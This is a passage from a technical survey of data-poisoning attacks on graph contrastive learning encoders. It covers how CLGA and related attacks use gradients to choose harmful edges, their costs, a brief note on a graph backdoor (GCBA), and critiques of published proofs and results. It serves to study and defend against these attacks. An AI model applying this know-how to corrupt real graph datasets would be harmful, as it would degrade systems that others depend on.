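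Zhang and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of GCA's embeddings. After CLGA or Metattack, more nodes crowded into the centre, between the clusters, where they are hard to assign to a class. Such maps distort distances, so they are weak evidence on their own. However, we would expect this crowding from the averaging example, since an edge between two classes pulls both its ends towards the space between them.

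### Which edges move an embedding most

In the averaging example, an inserted edge did most harm to a node with few neighbours. In and colleagues derive a similar result for a graph convolutional network with one layer and no nonlinear function. The attacker inserts an edge between nodes $i$ and $k$ in the first view and leaves the second view clean. Let $n_i$ be the degree of node $i$, $z_i^{(1)}$ and $z_i^{(2)}$ its embeddings in the two clean views, and $z_i^{\text{atk}}$ its embedding in the first view after the attack. Their result can be written as

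$$z_i^{(2)} - z_i^{\text{atk}} = e_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i+1}}\left(\alpha\, z_i^{(1)} - \frac{W x_k}{\sqrt{n_k+1}}\right).$$

The term $e_i = z_i^{(2)} - z_i^{(1)}$ is the difference that random alteration causes without an attack. The factor $\alpha$ appears because the new edge raises the degree of node $i$, which scales down the contributions the node already had. In and colleagues describe $\alpha$ only as a small constant less than 1. Working it out gives $\alpha = \sqrt{n_i+1}-\sqrt{n_i}$, which is 0.41 for a degree of 1 and 0.16 for a degree of 9.

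The formula yields three conditions for a large change:

- Node $i$ has a low degree, which makes the factor in front of the bracket large.
- The features of node $k$, after multiplication by the weights, differ strongly from the average around node $i$. Otherwise the two terms in the bracket partly cancel.
- Node $k$ has a low degree too, so that its features enter the average at nearly full strength.

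In and colleagues conclude that contrastive models are vulnerable to edges between dissimilar nodes of low degree. The formula is slightly inaccurate for the node's own features, because the new edge changes both degree factors in that term, but calculating the layer exactly leads to the same conclusion. The table shows how far the embedding of node $i$ moves if its old embedding has length 1, all nearby nodes have the same degree, and the weights leave the features unchanged.

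| Neighbours of each end before the attack | Identical features | Orthogonal features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The least harmful of these edges moves the embedding about a tenth as far as the most harmful one. Dissimilarity matters even more than this difference suggests, because a neighbour with identical features changes only the length of the embedding, which cosine similarity ignores. If the projection head preserves direction, such an edge has no effect on the positive similarity.

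The degree of the node at the other end of the inserted edge matters because a GCN uses it to scale that node's input. Suppose node $i$ has one genuine neighbour, which itself has nine neighbours. If the attacker connects node $i$ to an orthogonal node with one other neighbour, the layer gives the false neighbour a weight of 0.33 and the genuine one a weight of 0.18. The similarity between the new and old embeddings is 0.84. If the false neighbour has 99 other neighbours, its weight is 0.06 and the similarity is 0.99. A citation to an obscure paper on another topic therefore damages this node's embedding far more than a citation to a famous paper on that topic.

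#### The assumptions behind the derivation

The derivation assumes one layer, one inserted edge and fixed weights. It also treats $e_i$ as negligible, assuming that a trained encoder gives a node nearly the same embedding in two clean views. Feng, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning with Information Regularization*, give some reason to doubt this. In each of 60 steps, they removed edges and masked features with a probability of 3%, then compared the embeddings with those from the original graph. With 40% of the edges and features left, the average similarity on Amazon-Photo was below 0.5. With 16% left, it was below 0.2 on both Amazon-Photo and Amazon-Computers. The similarities varied widely between nodes, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. A typical view masks fewer features than these graphs, so its embeddings should change less, but for many nodes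 the change is probably not close to zero.

A more important assumption is that the edge is always in one view and never in the other. This fails for a poisoned graph because both views come from the same altered graph. With deletion rates of 30% and 40% for the two views, exactly one view contains the edge in 46% of steps. In another 42%, both views contain it, so both embeddings have the error and the distance between them does not measure it.

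The algebra is still useful for poisoning if it is used to compare the frozen encoder's final embeddings on the clean and poisoned graphs. Neither graph has random alterations, so $e_i$ is exactly zero, and the rest of the formula gives the movement of the embedding for fixed weights. It leaves out only the changes that poisoning makes to the weights. Most of the damage on Cora arises in the frozen encoder's final pass, so the conditions on degree and similarity probably carry over.

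A large movement is not always harmful, because an embedding may move a long way without crossing the boundary between two classes. The formula also describes only a single node, whereas an untargeted attacker cares about the whole graph. A node with few neighbours moves further than a well-connected one but passes the error on to fewer nodes through the second layer. The derivation does not show which kind of node, when attacked, causes the larger total loss of accuracy.

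In and colleagues also tested the prediction on real graphs. They trained GRACE on CiteSeer and on Coauthor-CS, a network of computer scientists who have written papers together, and calculated how strongly the loss depends on each entry of the adjacency matrix. An attack based on these values would mainly select pairs of dissimilar nodes with low degree. In a network as sparse as CiteSeer, however, most unconnected pairs fit that description, so even a random selection would show some of this pattern.

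### Whether GCA deletes the right edges

If the most damaging edges join nodes of low degree, GCA should have an advantage, because it deletes such edges more often. In the earlier example, GCA deleted an edge of low centrality with probability 0.51 at an overall rate of 30%. At a rate of 40%, the probability is 0.68. If one view uses the first rate and the other uses the second, the edge is in neither view 35% of the time and in both views only 16% of the time, compared with 42% in both under uniform deletion.

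In the GCA paper, Zhu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a well-known social network of a karate club divided into two groups around two coaches. GCA gave high importance to the edges around the coaches within each group and low importance to edges between peripheral members of different groups. Inserted edges often resemble those between peripheral members.

But GCA applies the same rule to genuine edges. When a little-cited paper cites another little-cited paper on its own topic, the edge between them has low centrality, and GCA deletes it as often as an inserted edge between two such papers. GCA deletes an inserted edge more often than a paper's genuine edges only if the genuine edges lead to better-connected papers. GCA also computes centrality on the poisoned graph, where every inserted edge has already raised the degrees of its two ends. An attacker who attaches several edges to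 one node therefore makes all of those edges look more important. Because GCA caps the deletion probability at 70%, even the least central edge is in both views at least 9% of the time.

The low centrality of an inserted edge does not protect the final embeddings when the encoder computes them from the complete graph. The GCN's scaling even gives such an edge a larger weight.

The experiments show no consistent benefit. Zhu, Ai and colleagues measured the following accuracies with 20% of the edges changed.

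| Dataset | Method | No attack | CLGA | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GRACE | 81.0% | 73.1% | 41.2% |
| Cora | GCA | 82.1% | 71.8% | 46.0% |
| CiteSeer | GRACE | 71.0% | 65.7% | 47.6% |
| CiteSeer | GCA | 72.4% | 60.5% | 48.8% |
| Cora-ML | GRACE | 82.5% | 75.4% | 31.6% |
| Cora-ML | GCA | 82.8% | 72.5% | 26.7% |
| Amazon-Photo | GRACE | 90.2% | 71.9% | 32.5% |
| Amazon-Photo | GCA | 89.2% | 73.1% | 45.4% |

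GCA does better than GRACE in four of the eight attacked cases and worse in the other four. Under Metattack, it does better on three of the four datasets, by almost 13 points on Amazon-Photo, but under CLGA it does worse on three of the four. One likely reason is that CLGA chooses its edges by training GCA, so the attack already accounts for the centrality rule.

### What attacks add and delete

Zhu, Ai and colleagues ran CLGA and Metattack on Cora and sorted the changed edges by whether the papers at each edge's two ends had the same topic (their class label). This shows whether real attacks insert the kind of edge described in the averaging example.

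| Attack | Budget | Inserted within a class | Inserted between classes | Deleted within a class | Deleted between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLGA | 5% | 18 | 232 | 3 | 0 |
| CLGA | 20% | 77 | 912 | 21 | 3 |
| Metattack | 5% | 3 | 248 | 2 | 0 |
| Metattack | 20% | 25 | 914 | 68 | 6 |

At a budget of 5%, each attack made 253 changes, although 5% of the 5,278 edges the paper lists for Cora would be about 264. The attacks probably ran on Cora's largest connected component, which has 5,069 edges, because the totals at all four budgets in the paper match that edge count.

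At the lower budget, CLGA inserted 250 edges, and 232 of them (93%) join different classes. Most of that 93% is due to Cora having seven classes, with 818, 426, 418, 351, 298, 217 and 180 papers. Two papers drawn at random belong to different classes 82% of the time, so 250 random insertions would include about 205 between classes. CLGA made 27 more than that, which is well beyond what chance would explain, and it inserted edges within a class less than half as often as a random attacker would. CLGA achieved this without labels. Metattack, which uses them, reached 99%.

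The number of deletions also has to be compared with the number of edges available to delete. Cora has about 690 pairs of nodes without an edge for every existing edge, or about 610 in its largest connected part. An attacker who changed 253 random pairs would on average delete less than one edge. CLGA deleted three, and at the 20% budget it deleted 24, where a random choice would delete one or two. Both attacks therefore delete a larger share of the existing edges than they insert of the absent ones. They still make mostly insertions because a damaging pair is easier to find among three million absent edges than among five thousand existing ones.

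If the 500 ends of the 250 inserted edges all fell on different papers, almost a fifth of the papers in Cora would gain a false neighbour, and the second layer would pass the change on to those papers' neighbours.

#### Two measures of homophily

Zhu, Ai and colleagues summarise these changes with two measures. One is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class,

$$h_y = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y_j],$$

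where $E$ is the set of edges and $y_i$ is the class of node $i$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y_i=y_j]$ is 1 if the two classes are equal and 0 otherwise. A high $h_y$ means strong homophily, but calculating it requires labels.

The other measure uses only the features:

$$\delta_x = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_j}}\right\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(X^\top L X), \qquad L = I - \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

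The measure $\delta_x$ sums, over all edges, the squared distance between the features of the two ends after scaling by their degrees. A low $\delta_x$ means strong homophily. Because $\delta_x$ is not averaged over edges, it is suitable for comparing versions of one graph but not different graphs.

In the four-node graph from the beginning of the report, if each of the two connected pairs is a class, $h_y$ is 1 and $\delta_x$ is 0 before the attack. After the attacker joins nodes 2 and 3, $h_y$ falls to 2/3 and $\delta_x$ rises to 0.35. The new edge contributes 0.33, and the genuine edge between nodes 1 and 2 contributes the remaining 0.02 because those nodes no longer have equal degrees.

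A defender without labels can calculate $\delta_x$, which Zhu, Ai and colleagues later use to clean a graph. But $\delta_x$ only approximates $h_y$, because two papers on the same topic may share few words, and an attacker may connect papers on different topics that share many.

On the poisoned versions of Cora, GRACE was more accurate when $h_y$ was higher and $\delta_x$ was lower. Zhu, Ai and colleagues infer that the attacks work by reducing homophily. But within each attack, a larger budget lowers both homophily and accuracy, so the two would correlate even if something else about the extra edges reduced accuracy.

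These attacks commonly lower label homophily, $h_y$, but the drop does not determine how much harm they do. With 20% of the edges changed, CLGA inserted 912 edges between classes and Metattack inserted 914. If about four fifths of the edges joined papers on the same topic before the attack, a common figure for Cora, $h_y$ is about 0.68 afterwards in both cases. Yet GRACE's accuracy was 73.1% under CLGA and 41.2% under Metattack, a gap of about 32 points. An edge's effect depends heavily on which nodes it touches, and $h_y$ reflects only how many edges run between classes. Metattack also used the labels and the division into training and test nodes, which helped it choose where to place its edges.

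### The mutual-information argument

Zhu, Ai and colleagues also present a theorem that CLGA and Metattack both harm contrastive learning by reducing the mutual information $I(G;Z)$ between the graph $G$ and its embeddings $Z$. Their proof does not establish this for either attack.

For CLGA, the proof starts from the result that the negative of the contrastive loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. If $G^p$ is the poisoned graph and $Z^p$ its embeddings, then

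$$I(G;Z) \ge -\mathcal{L}(G), \qquad I(G^p;Z^p) \ge -\mathcal{L}(G^p).$$

CLGA chooses edges that raise the loss, so the lower bound on mutual information is smaller for the poisoned graph than for the clean one. The proof's conclusion is that the mutual information is smaller too, but this does not follow, because mutual information can rise while its lower bound falls. For example, the bounds could be 3 for the clean graph and 2 for the poisoned one while the true values are 4 and 5. The conclusion would follow if the two bounds were equally tight, or if there were an upper bound for the poisoned graph, but the proof provides neither.

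Both bounds are also trivially true, for the reason given earlier for GRACE. Feng and colleagues use a more informative form that adds $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of negatives. For GRACE on Cora, $\log k$ is about 8.6. Adding this term can make the bound positive, but the difference in the bound between the clean and the poisoned graph stays the same, and the argument still has the same gap.

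For Metattack, the proof uses the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, the standard loss for training a classifier, which Metattack raises. Let $Y$ be the labels. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain a quantity is, and the divergence $D$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The proof first splits the loss into

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = H(Y) + D(p_Y\,\|\,p_Z),$$

where $p_Y$ is the distribution of the labels and $p_Z$ is the one derived from the embeddings. It then arrives at

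$$I(G;Z) = H(G) - \mathcal{L}_{CE} + I(Y;Z) + D(p_Y\,\|\,p_Z) + H(Y|G,Z) - H(G|Y,Z).$$

Because $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ has a minus sign, Zhu, Ai and colleagues conclude that the mutual information must fall when the loss rises. This would be true if the other terms stayed fixed, but they can move as well. One of them moves by exactly the amount needed to cancel the effect. An attack on the edges does not change the labels, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and by the first equation any rise in $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is an equal rise in $D(p_Y\,\|\,p_Z)$. The two terms together always equal $-H(Y)$, which leaves

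$$I(G;Z) = H(G) - H(Y) + I(Y;Z) + H(Y|G,Z) - H(G|Y,Z).$$

The cross-entropy loss has dropped out. The equation therefore implies nothing about how the mutual information changes when Metattack raises the loss.

The term $I(Y;Z)$, which measures how much the embeddings reveal about the labels, is closer to what matters for classification. The fall in accuracy under both attacks suggests that it decreases. The theorem instead concerns the mutual information between the clean embeddings and the clean graph, and between the poisoned embeddings and the poisoned graph, false edges included. An encoder that accurately recorded every inserted citation could produce embeddings that have high mutual information with the poisoned graph but would still place papers among the wrong topics.

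## How attackers choose edges without labels

An attacker without labels can still compute the training loss as well as the defender can. Label-free attacks look for edges that keep this loss as high as possible even after the model has trained on the altered graph, whereas an attacker with labels can look for edges that cause classification errors. Label-free attacks differ mainly in which model's loss they use and in how they estimate an edge's effect without testing millions of edges.

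### The random-walk attack

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, were the first to attack node embeddings trained without labels. They attacked DeepWalk, an older method that uses only the graph's edges, not node features. DeepWalk takes many random walks through the graph and gives similar embeddings to nodes that often occur close together on a walk. The attacker can't use gradients directly, because sampling a random walk is not differentiable.

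Bojchevski and Günnemann avoided the walks with the help of an earlier mathematical result. DeepWalk in effect compresses the matrix $\log\max(M,1)$, where

$$M = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\left(\sum_{s=1}^{T}P^{s}\right)D^{-1}, \qquad P = D^{-1}A.$$

$D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, so $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a walk at node $i$ steps to node $j$. $T$ is the greatest distance along a walk at which two nodes still count as close, $b$ is the number of negative examples, and $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ is the sum of all entries of $A$. The singular values $\sigma_p$ of the compressed matrix measure how much each of its independent patterns contributes. If an embedding has 64 numbers, the best embeddings keep the 64 largest singular values, and the loss from leaving out the rest is $\sqrt{\sum_{p>64}\sigma_p^2}$. An attacker can therefore compute the loss for any graph without sampling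 walks or training anything.

Recomputing the singular values for every possible edge would still take too long, so the attack estimates how an edge shifts them. It starts from the eigenvalues $\lambda$ and eigenvectors $u$ that solve $Au = \lambda Du$. Flipping the pair $(i,j)$ adds $w$ to two entries of $A$ and to the degrees of both nodes, with $w = 1$ for an insertion and $w = -1$ for a deletion. To a first approximation, the eigenvalue then moves by

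$$\Delta\lambda \approx w\left(2u_iu_j - \lambda\,(u_i^2+u_j^2)\right).$$

The first term comes from the change in $A$ and the second from the change in $D$. Everything on the right is known before the flip, so each estimate takes only a few multiplications. The attack randomly samples 20,000 node pairs that have no edge, estimates the loss for each and inserts the highest-scoring ones all at once. Calculating the shifts takes a few seconds. On Cora, the estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss, compared with 0.11 for estimates from an ordinary gradient.

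On PolBlogs, the attack added 6% more edges and lowered DeepWalk's classification performance by more than 23%. It still did damage when Bojchevski and Günnemann barred the attacker from changing edges at a random half of the nodes, which left only about a quarter of all node pairs available. That restriction is closer to the position of someone who controls only some of the accounts on a social network.

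The attack is much less effective against graph contrastive learning. When Zhang and colleagues used it to poison Cora for GCA, accuracy was 74.9% with 1% of the edges changed, 77.1% with 5% and 76.7% with 10%. On CiteSeer, GCA was more accurate with 10% of the edges changed (66.1%) than with 1% (64.4%). Kato and colleagues attribute the failure to the attack using only random walks. The attack has no access to the features, so it cannot distinguish an edge between two papers with the same vocabulary, which would barely affect a GCN, from an edge between two papers with nothing in common.

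Scoring all the candidates on the clean graph is a less likely explanation, because Bojchevski and Günnemann periodically recomputed the exact eigenvalues during the attack and found no benefit.

They reported that their attack carries over to other models, including a GCN, but the evidence for the GCN was thin. In that test they deleted edges from their version of Cora instead of inserting them. Deleting 250 edges lowered the GCN's score by 3.3%, and deleting 500 lowered it by only 2.3%. A simple rule that deletes the 250 most central edges lowered it by 6.3%.

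### How CLGA scores an edge

CLGA attacks the contrastive loss itself. The attacker looks for an altered adjacency matrix $\hat A$ that solves

$$\max_{\hat A}\;\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat A_1,X_1),\,f_{\theta^*}(\hat A_2,X_2)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta}(\hat A_1,X_1),\,f_{\theta}(\hat A_2,X_2)\big),$$

within the attack budget. Here $(\hat A_1,X_1)$ and $(\hat A_2,X_2)$ are two random views of the altered graph. The same loss appears at both levels. The defender's training chooses the weights that lower it, and the attacker chooses the edges that keep it high in spite of that.

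Finding an exact solution is computationally infeasible. Cora has 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so a budget of only two changes allows 6.7 trillion combinations, and each would need its own training run.

CLGA treats every entry of the adjacency matrix as a continuous variable, since the formula of a GCN works with any number there, not just 0 and 1. Backpropagation, which ordinary training uses to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, can therefore also compute the gradient with respect to each entry. Inserting an absent edge should raise the loss if its gradient is positive, and deleting an existing edge should raise the loss if its gradient is negative. CLGA inserts or deletes the edge with the largest absolute gradient among those that meet either condition.

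A small example shows how this finds harmful edges without labels. Six papers form two chains, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6. The papers in the first chain all contain the same single word, and those in the second all contain another. The layer takes an unweighted average over each paper and its neighbours, the temperature is 0.4, there is no projection head, and both views are unaltered copies of the graph. The contrastive loss before any insertion is 1.703. The table compares three possible insertions.

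| Inserted edge | What it joins | Gradient | Actual change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Two papers with the same word | 0 | 0 |
| 2–5 | The middles of the two chains | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| 3–4 | The ends of the two chains | 0.075 | 0.030 |

The gradient is zero for the edge within a chain and highest for the edge between dissimilar papers with few neighbours. An attacker can find the boundary between the two topics from the words alone. The effect predicted by the gradient is more than twice the actual effect, because the gradient describes a tiny increase in an entry, while a flip changes the entry from 0 to 1. It still ranks the edges correctly in this case.

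Both views contain the inserted edge, so the positive pairs still agree perfectly, and the loss rises only because of the negative pairs. An attacker using BGRL's loss, which has no negative pairs, would find no gradient in this example.

#### Noise from the random views

Real views are randomly altered copies of the graph, and the differences between them also produce gradients. When a genuine edge is in only one of the two views, its gradients in the two views have opposite signs. An attacker who looked only at the view without the edge would take the negative gradient as a reason to delete the edge from the graph, even though that gradient comes only from the random alteration.

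CLGA adds the gradients from both views, so most of this false signal cancels. At Zhang and colleagues' deletion rates, the problem affects about 2,400 of Cora's edges in each draw.

Other noise remains. If a draw masks some of a paper's words or removes some of its neighbours, the paper's embedding shifts, and so do the gradients for all the edges it might receive. CLGA therefore draws several pairs of views with the same trained encoder and adds up all their gradients:

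$$\nabla = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L^{k}}{\partial \hat A_1^{k}}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L^{k}}{\partial \hat A_2^{k}}\right).$$

Only the ranking of the pairs matters, so a sum works as well as an average. If the draws are independent, the random error relative to the signal shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so ten draws reduce it to about a third. Kato and colleagues adopted both steps in EdgePruner, their method for removing inserted edges, and used ten draws.

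#### One flip per round

After each flip, CLGA retrains the encoder on the altered graph and computes new gradients, because the old ones are out of date. The flip has changed the degrees of two nodes, which changes the weight that any further edge at those nodes would receive. Training on the false edge also changes the encoder's parameters, as it will later change those of the defender's encoder.

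An attacker who works this way needs the graph, the features and a reasonable idea of how the defender will train. Kato and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the target model's parameters, for example through a leak, as the worst case for the defender. But knowing the parameters matters less than knowing the training method, since CLGA trains its own encoder in every round and the defender trains only after the poisoning. The attacker may not even need to know the exact method. In experiments by Zhu, Ai and colleagues, CLGA also lowered the accuracy of DGI, whose loss is quite different from GCA's.

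### What the search costs

CLGA retrains its model once for each edge it flips. When Kato and colleagues ran it on Cora with a budget of 10%, it made 528 flips, all of them insertions. If each retraining took the 200 steps that GRACE uses on Cora, the attack would need 105,600 training steps, compared with 200 for the defender who then trains on the poisoned graph.

This is feasible for a graph of Cora's size, and an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset only has to do it once. Memory is a harder limit. The gradient has an entry for every ordered pair of nodes, so memory grows with the square of the number of nodes. At four bytes per entry, one gradient matrix takes the following amounts of memory.

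| Graph | Nodes | Entries | Memory for one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7.3 million | 29 MB |
| Amazon-Computers | 13,752 | 189 million | 0.76 GB |
| Physicists who write papers together | 34,493 | 1.2 billion | 4.8 GB |
| A social network with a million users | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 4 TB |

The attack needs several matrices of this size at once, including the similarities between all nodes that the contrastive loss compares. Kato and colleagues' graphics card had 24 GB of memory, which was too little to run CLGA on the whole of Amazon-Computers, Amazon-Photo or their two co-authorship networks. They attacked subgraphs of 5,000 nodes instead, so their results for these four datasets apply to parts of the networks.

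The random-walk attack needs far less computation than CLGA because it scores, just once, only 20,000 absent pairs, about 0.5% of those in Cora. CLGA scores every pair again in every round.

### CLGA against GCA

Zhang and colleagues tested CLGA against GCA on Cora, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, with budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%, and averaged ten runs. They compared CLGA with the random-walk attack and with several attacks that use labels, including Metattack, which raises a classifier's loss, and DICE. DICE uses no model. It deletes random edges within classes and inserts random edges between classes. The table gives GCA's accuracy after each attack.

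| Attack | Uses labels | Cora, 1% | Cora, 5% | Cora, 10% | CiteSeer, 10% | PolBlogs, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | Yes | 75.9% | 69.3% | 61.7% | 29.5% | 80.1% |
| DICE | Yes | 77.1% | 76.4% | 72.4% | 52.5% | 73.9% |
| Random-walk attack | No | 74.9% | 77.1% | 76.7% | 66.1% | 78.9% |
| CLGA | No | 73.2% | 71.9% | 68.1% | 53.7% | 77.3% |

CLGA, which doesn't use labels, did more damage than the random-walk attack at every budget on all three datasets. How it compared with Metattack, which does use labels, depended on the dataset. On Cora, Metattack did 6.4 percentage points more damage than CLGA at a 10% budget but slightly less at 1%. On CiteSeer, Metattack did 24 points more damage at 10%.

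CLGA compares less favorably with DICE, which did more damage in five of the nine combinations of dataset and budget (PolBlogs at 5% and 10%, and CiteSeer at all three budgets). CLGA did more damage in the other four. Choosing edges at random with knowledge of the classes can therefore do more damage than using hundreds of retrainings to choose them without that knowledge. PolBlogs is a particularly poor setting for CLGA because its features are random numbers. Two blogs with dissimilar features are no more likely to belong to opposite political camps than any other two, so the attack can learn about the camps only from the links.

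Zhang and colleagues' table has no row for the clean graph, so it does not show how much accuracy GCA lost. The weakest attacks on Cora left GCA at about 77%, which suggests that its clean accuracy was at least that high. In and colleagues measured 81.5% for GCA on clean Cora, and Zhu, Ai and colleagues measured 82.1%. If GCA's clean accuracy in this experiment was between 77% and 82%, CLGA lowered it by about 9 to 14 points at a budget of 10%.

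Later measurements found that CLGA did less damage. Zhu, Ai and colleagues had to change 20% of the edges to lower GCA's accuracy on Cora to 71.8%, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 71.9% after changing 5%. The two groups may have divided the nodes or tuned GCA differently, and Zhu, Ai and colleagues probably used only the largest connected part of the graph. It is therefore hard to judge CLGA's strength from a single figure without knowing the experimental set-up.

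#### Link prediction

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the poisoned embeddings could still predict missing edges. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen real edge higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On Cora at 10%, the AUC was 0.842 under CLGA, 0.850 under Metattack, 0.859 under DICE and 0.910 under the random-walk attack.

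CLGA did the most damage in link prediction, though only slightly more than Metattack. Labels probably help less in this task because Metattack picks edges that hurt topic classification, which link prediction does not involve. An attacker who degrades the embeddings in general does not need to know which task will use them.

The order changes on the other two datasets. Metattack did more damage than CLGA on CiteSeer at 10% (0.854 against 0.861), and DICE did the most damage on PolBlogs (0.835 against 0.856 for CLGA). The clean AUC is missing from these results too. For MinMax, another attack that uses labels, the three values for PolBlogs are identical to the three for CiteSeer to four decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error.

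### Attacks after CLGA

#### Testing edges before choosing one

In the six-paper example, the gradient overstated the effect of an edge but ranked the edges correctly. In a real graph, the pair with the largest gradient may not do the most damage when flipped. *MCGCL* (Zhang, Qin and Zhang, 2024) keeps the structure of CLGA but adds a check. It separately flips each of the 128 pairs with the strongest gradients, computes the contrastive loss with the already trained encoder, and keeps the flip with the highest loss. The check requires up to 128 extra evaluations per round but no further training.

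The attack also smooths the gradients over time by adding 0.85 times the previously accumulated gradient to each new one. A gradient from ten steps back therefore still counts about a fifth as much as the current one. This makes the attack less likely to choose a pair that scored highly because of one unusual draw.

With 10% of Cora's edges changed, GCA's accuracy was 65.0% under the new attack and 68.1% under CLGA, and the AUC for link prediction was 0.836 and 0.842, respectively. The new attack also lowered accuracy more than CLGA at 10% on CiteSeer (52.1% against 53.7%) and PolBlogs (75.7% against 77.3%). At 1% on Cora, it lowered accuracy less (74.5% against 73.2%).

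These gains are too small to be certain. Zhang, Qin and Zhang took CLGA's figures from the original paper, including the repeated values for MinMax, instead of rerunning the attack. They also tuned the number of candidates and the smoothing factor of their own attack. Their separate tests of the two changes do not show that both are needed. On Cora at 10%, smoothing alone gave an accuracy of 65.1%, almost as low as the two together. For link prediction, testing candidates alone gave an AUC of 0.828, better for the attacker than the combination.

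The random-walk attack was originally aimed at DeepWalk. With 10% of Cora's edges changed, DeepWalk's accuracy was 62.8% under that attack and 63.8% under CLGA. GCA's accuracy, however, was more than eight points higher under the random-walk attack than under CLGA. The strength of a label-free attack seems to depend mostly on how well the loss it raises matches the model it attacks.

#### Adding nodes and changing features

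According to its abstract, the attack in *PAGCL* (2023) inserts new nodes and alters the feature matrix in addition to using the gradients of the contrastive views, and it does more damage than comparable attacks, including ones that use labels. Inserting nodes is realistic, since they can represent fake accounts. But the attacker can also set those nodes' features, which an edge count doesn't include, so comparing PAGCL with CLGA at an equal number of edges doesn't compare them at equal effort.

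Backdoor attacks also add nodes but have a different aim. *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCBA, in which the encoder behaves normally until the attacker connects a special trigger node to another node. That node's embedding then moves to a place the attacker has chosen. In the version that poisons the training data, the attacker needs to know some nodes of the target class.

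#### A contrastive loss against models trained with labels

The attacker can use a contrastive loss even if the defender does not. *VGFL-SA* (Chen and Zhou, 2025) applies the idea to vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different features and edges for the same nodes. A bank and an online shop, for example, might have the same customers but different data about them. Each organisation trains its own graph neural network and sends only the embeddings to a central server, which joins them and classifies the nodes. An attacker inside one organisation may have no labels.

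VGFL-SA sums the gradients of two views and flips one edge at a time, as CLGA does, but it makes the views differently to reduce noise. It both deletes and adds edges, with probabilities that depend on node degrees, and it shuffles features among nodes instead of masking them.

Chen and Zhou tested it with five organisations, two of them poisoned, and a budget of 10%. The networks they attacked learned from labels, so the results are not direct evidence about contrastive encoders. The table gives the accuracy on Cora when every organisation uses a GCN.

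| Attack on Cora | Uses labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.1% |
| Random changes | No | 64.4% |
| Random-walk attack | No | 61.6% |
| VGFL-SA with random views | No | 61.5% |
| VGFL-SA | No | 59.9% |
| Metattack | Yes | 58.1% |

In the fourth row, Chen and Zhou altered both edges and features at random. This version did 1.6 points less damage and was no better than the random-walk attack. Random edge changes alone gave 60.8% and random feature changes alone gave 60.3%. The same order holds for CiteSeer and PubMed, and for two other kinds of network. The differences are small but consistent, and they support the idea that noisy views mislead the attacker. Chen and Zhou did not compare against CLGA, so it is unclear whether their views are better than CLGA's.

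The rule for deleting edges has the same form as the one in GCA but lacks GCA's overall deletion rate. As printed, it would delete every edge of average or below-average importance. The matching rule for additions would insert every absent edge of average or above-average importance, which would make the view extremely dense. The experiments presumably used another setting that the formulas omit.

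Shuffling the features is also a surprising choice, because VGFL-SA uses the shuffled graphs as the views that should agree, whereas DGI shuffles features to make its corrupted graph.

#### Attacking without views

Peng and Xu (2026), in *Unsupervised graph poisoning via augmentation-free cluster contrast*, drop the random views. They argue in the abstract that the gradients in attacks such as CLGA vary too much from draw to draw and are biased. Averaging over more draws reduces the variation but not the bias. If the views differ systematically from the full graph, for instance by having only 60% or 70% of its edges, the average gradient is still computed from sparser graphs, however many views are drawn.

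Whether this counts as a bias depends on where the damage occurs. The defender's encoder trains on sparse views, so the gradient averaged over those views is the right guide for an attacker who wants to disrupt training. But the comparison of poisoning and evasion by In and colleagues suggests that the final pass over the full graph matters more than training. That favours computing the gradients on the full graph, as Peng and Xu do.

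Without views, the attack has no pairs of embeddings to compare, so it needs another objective. It groups the nodes into clusters and treats each node's cluster as its label. It then selects edges that make the members of a cluster less consistent with one another and move nodes away from their cluster's prototype, a single embedding that represents the whole cluster. The clusters substitute for the class information that makes Metattack and DICE effective. The attack can only be as good as the clusters, and it would presumably work poorly on a graph such as PolBlogs if the clusters relied on the random features.

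Peng and Xu also choose several structurally independent edges to flip in each round. If the edges are far enough apart, one flip hardly changes the gradient for the next, so there is little reason to retrain between flips. With ten flips per round, for example, a budget of 528 flips on Cora would need 53 rounds instead of 528. They report in the abstract that the attack consistently outperforms earlier label-free attacks and scales well.

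## How the weakness differs from that of supervised graph neural networks

A supervised GCN and a contrastive encoder usually have the same layers, so an inserted edge corrupts their averages in the same way. They differ in how they learn and in how people use the result.

| | Supervised GCN | Contrastive encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Known labels of some nodes | Agreement between two views of the graph |
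| What a matched attack uses | Graph, features and some labels | Graph, features and the training method |
| What a poisoned model harms | Usually one classification task | Every task that uses the embeddings |
| What a defender can check edges against | Features and labels | Features only |

Supervised graph neural networks learn from labels, which come from outside the graph. If an attacker inserts a citation between papers on two different topics, both papers keep their labels, and the classification loss still penalises weights that confuse the topics. Contrastive training doesn't use labels. Its signal comes from altered copies of a graph that may already contain the attacker's edges, as In and colleagues point out.

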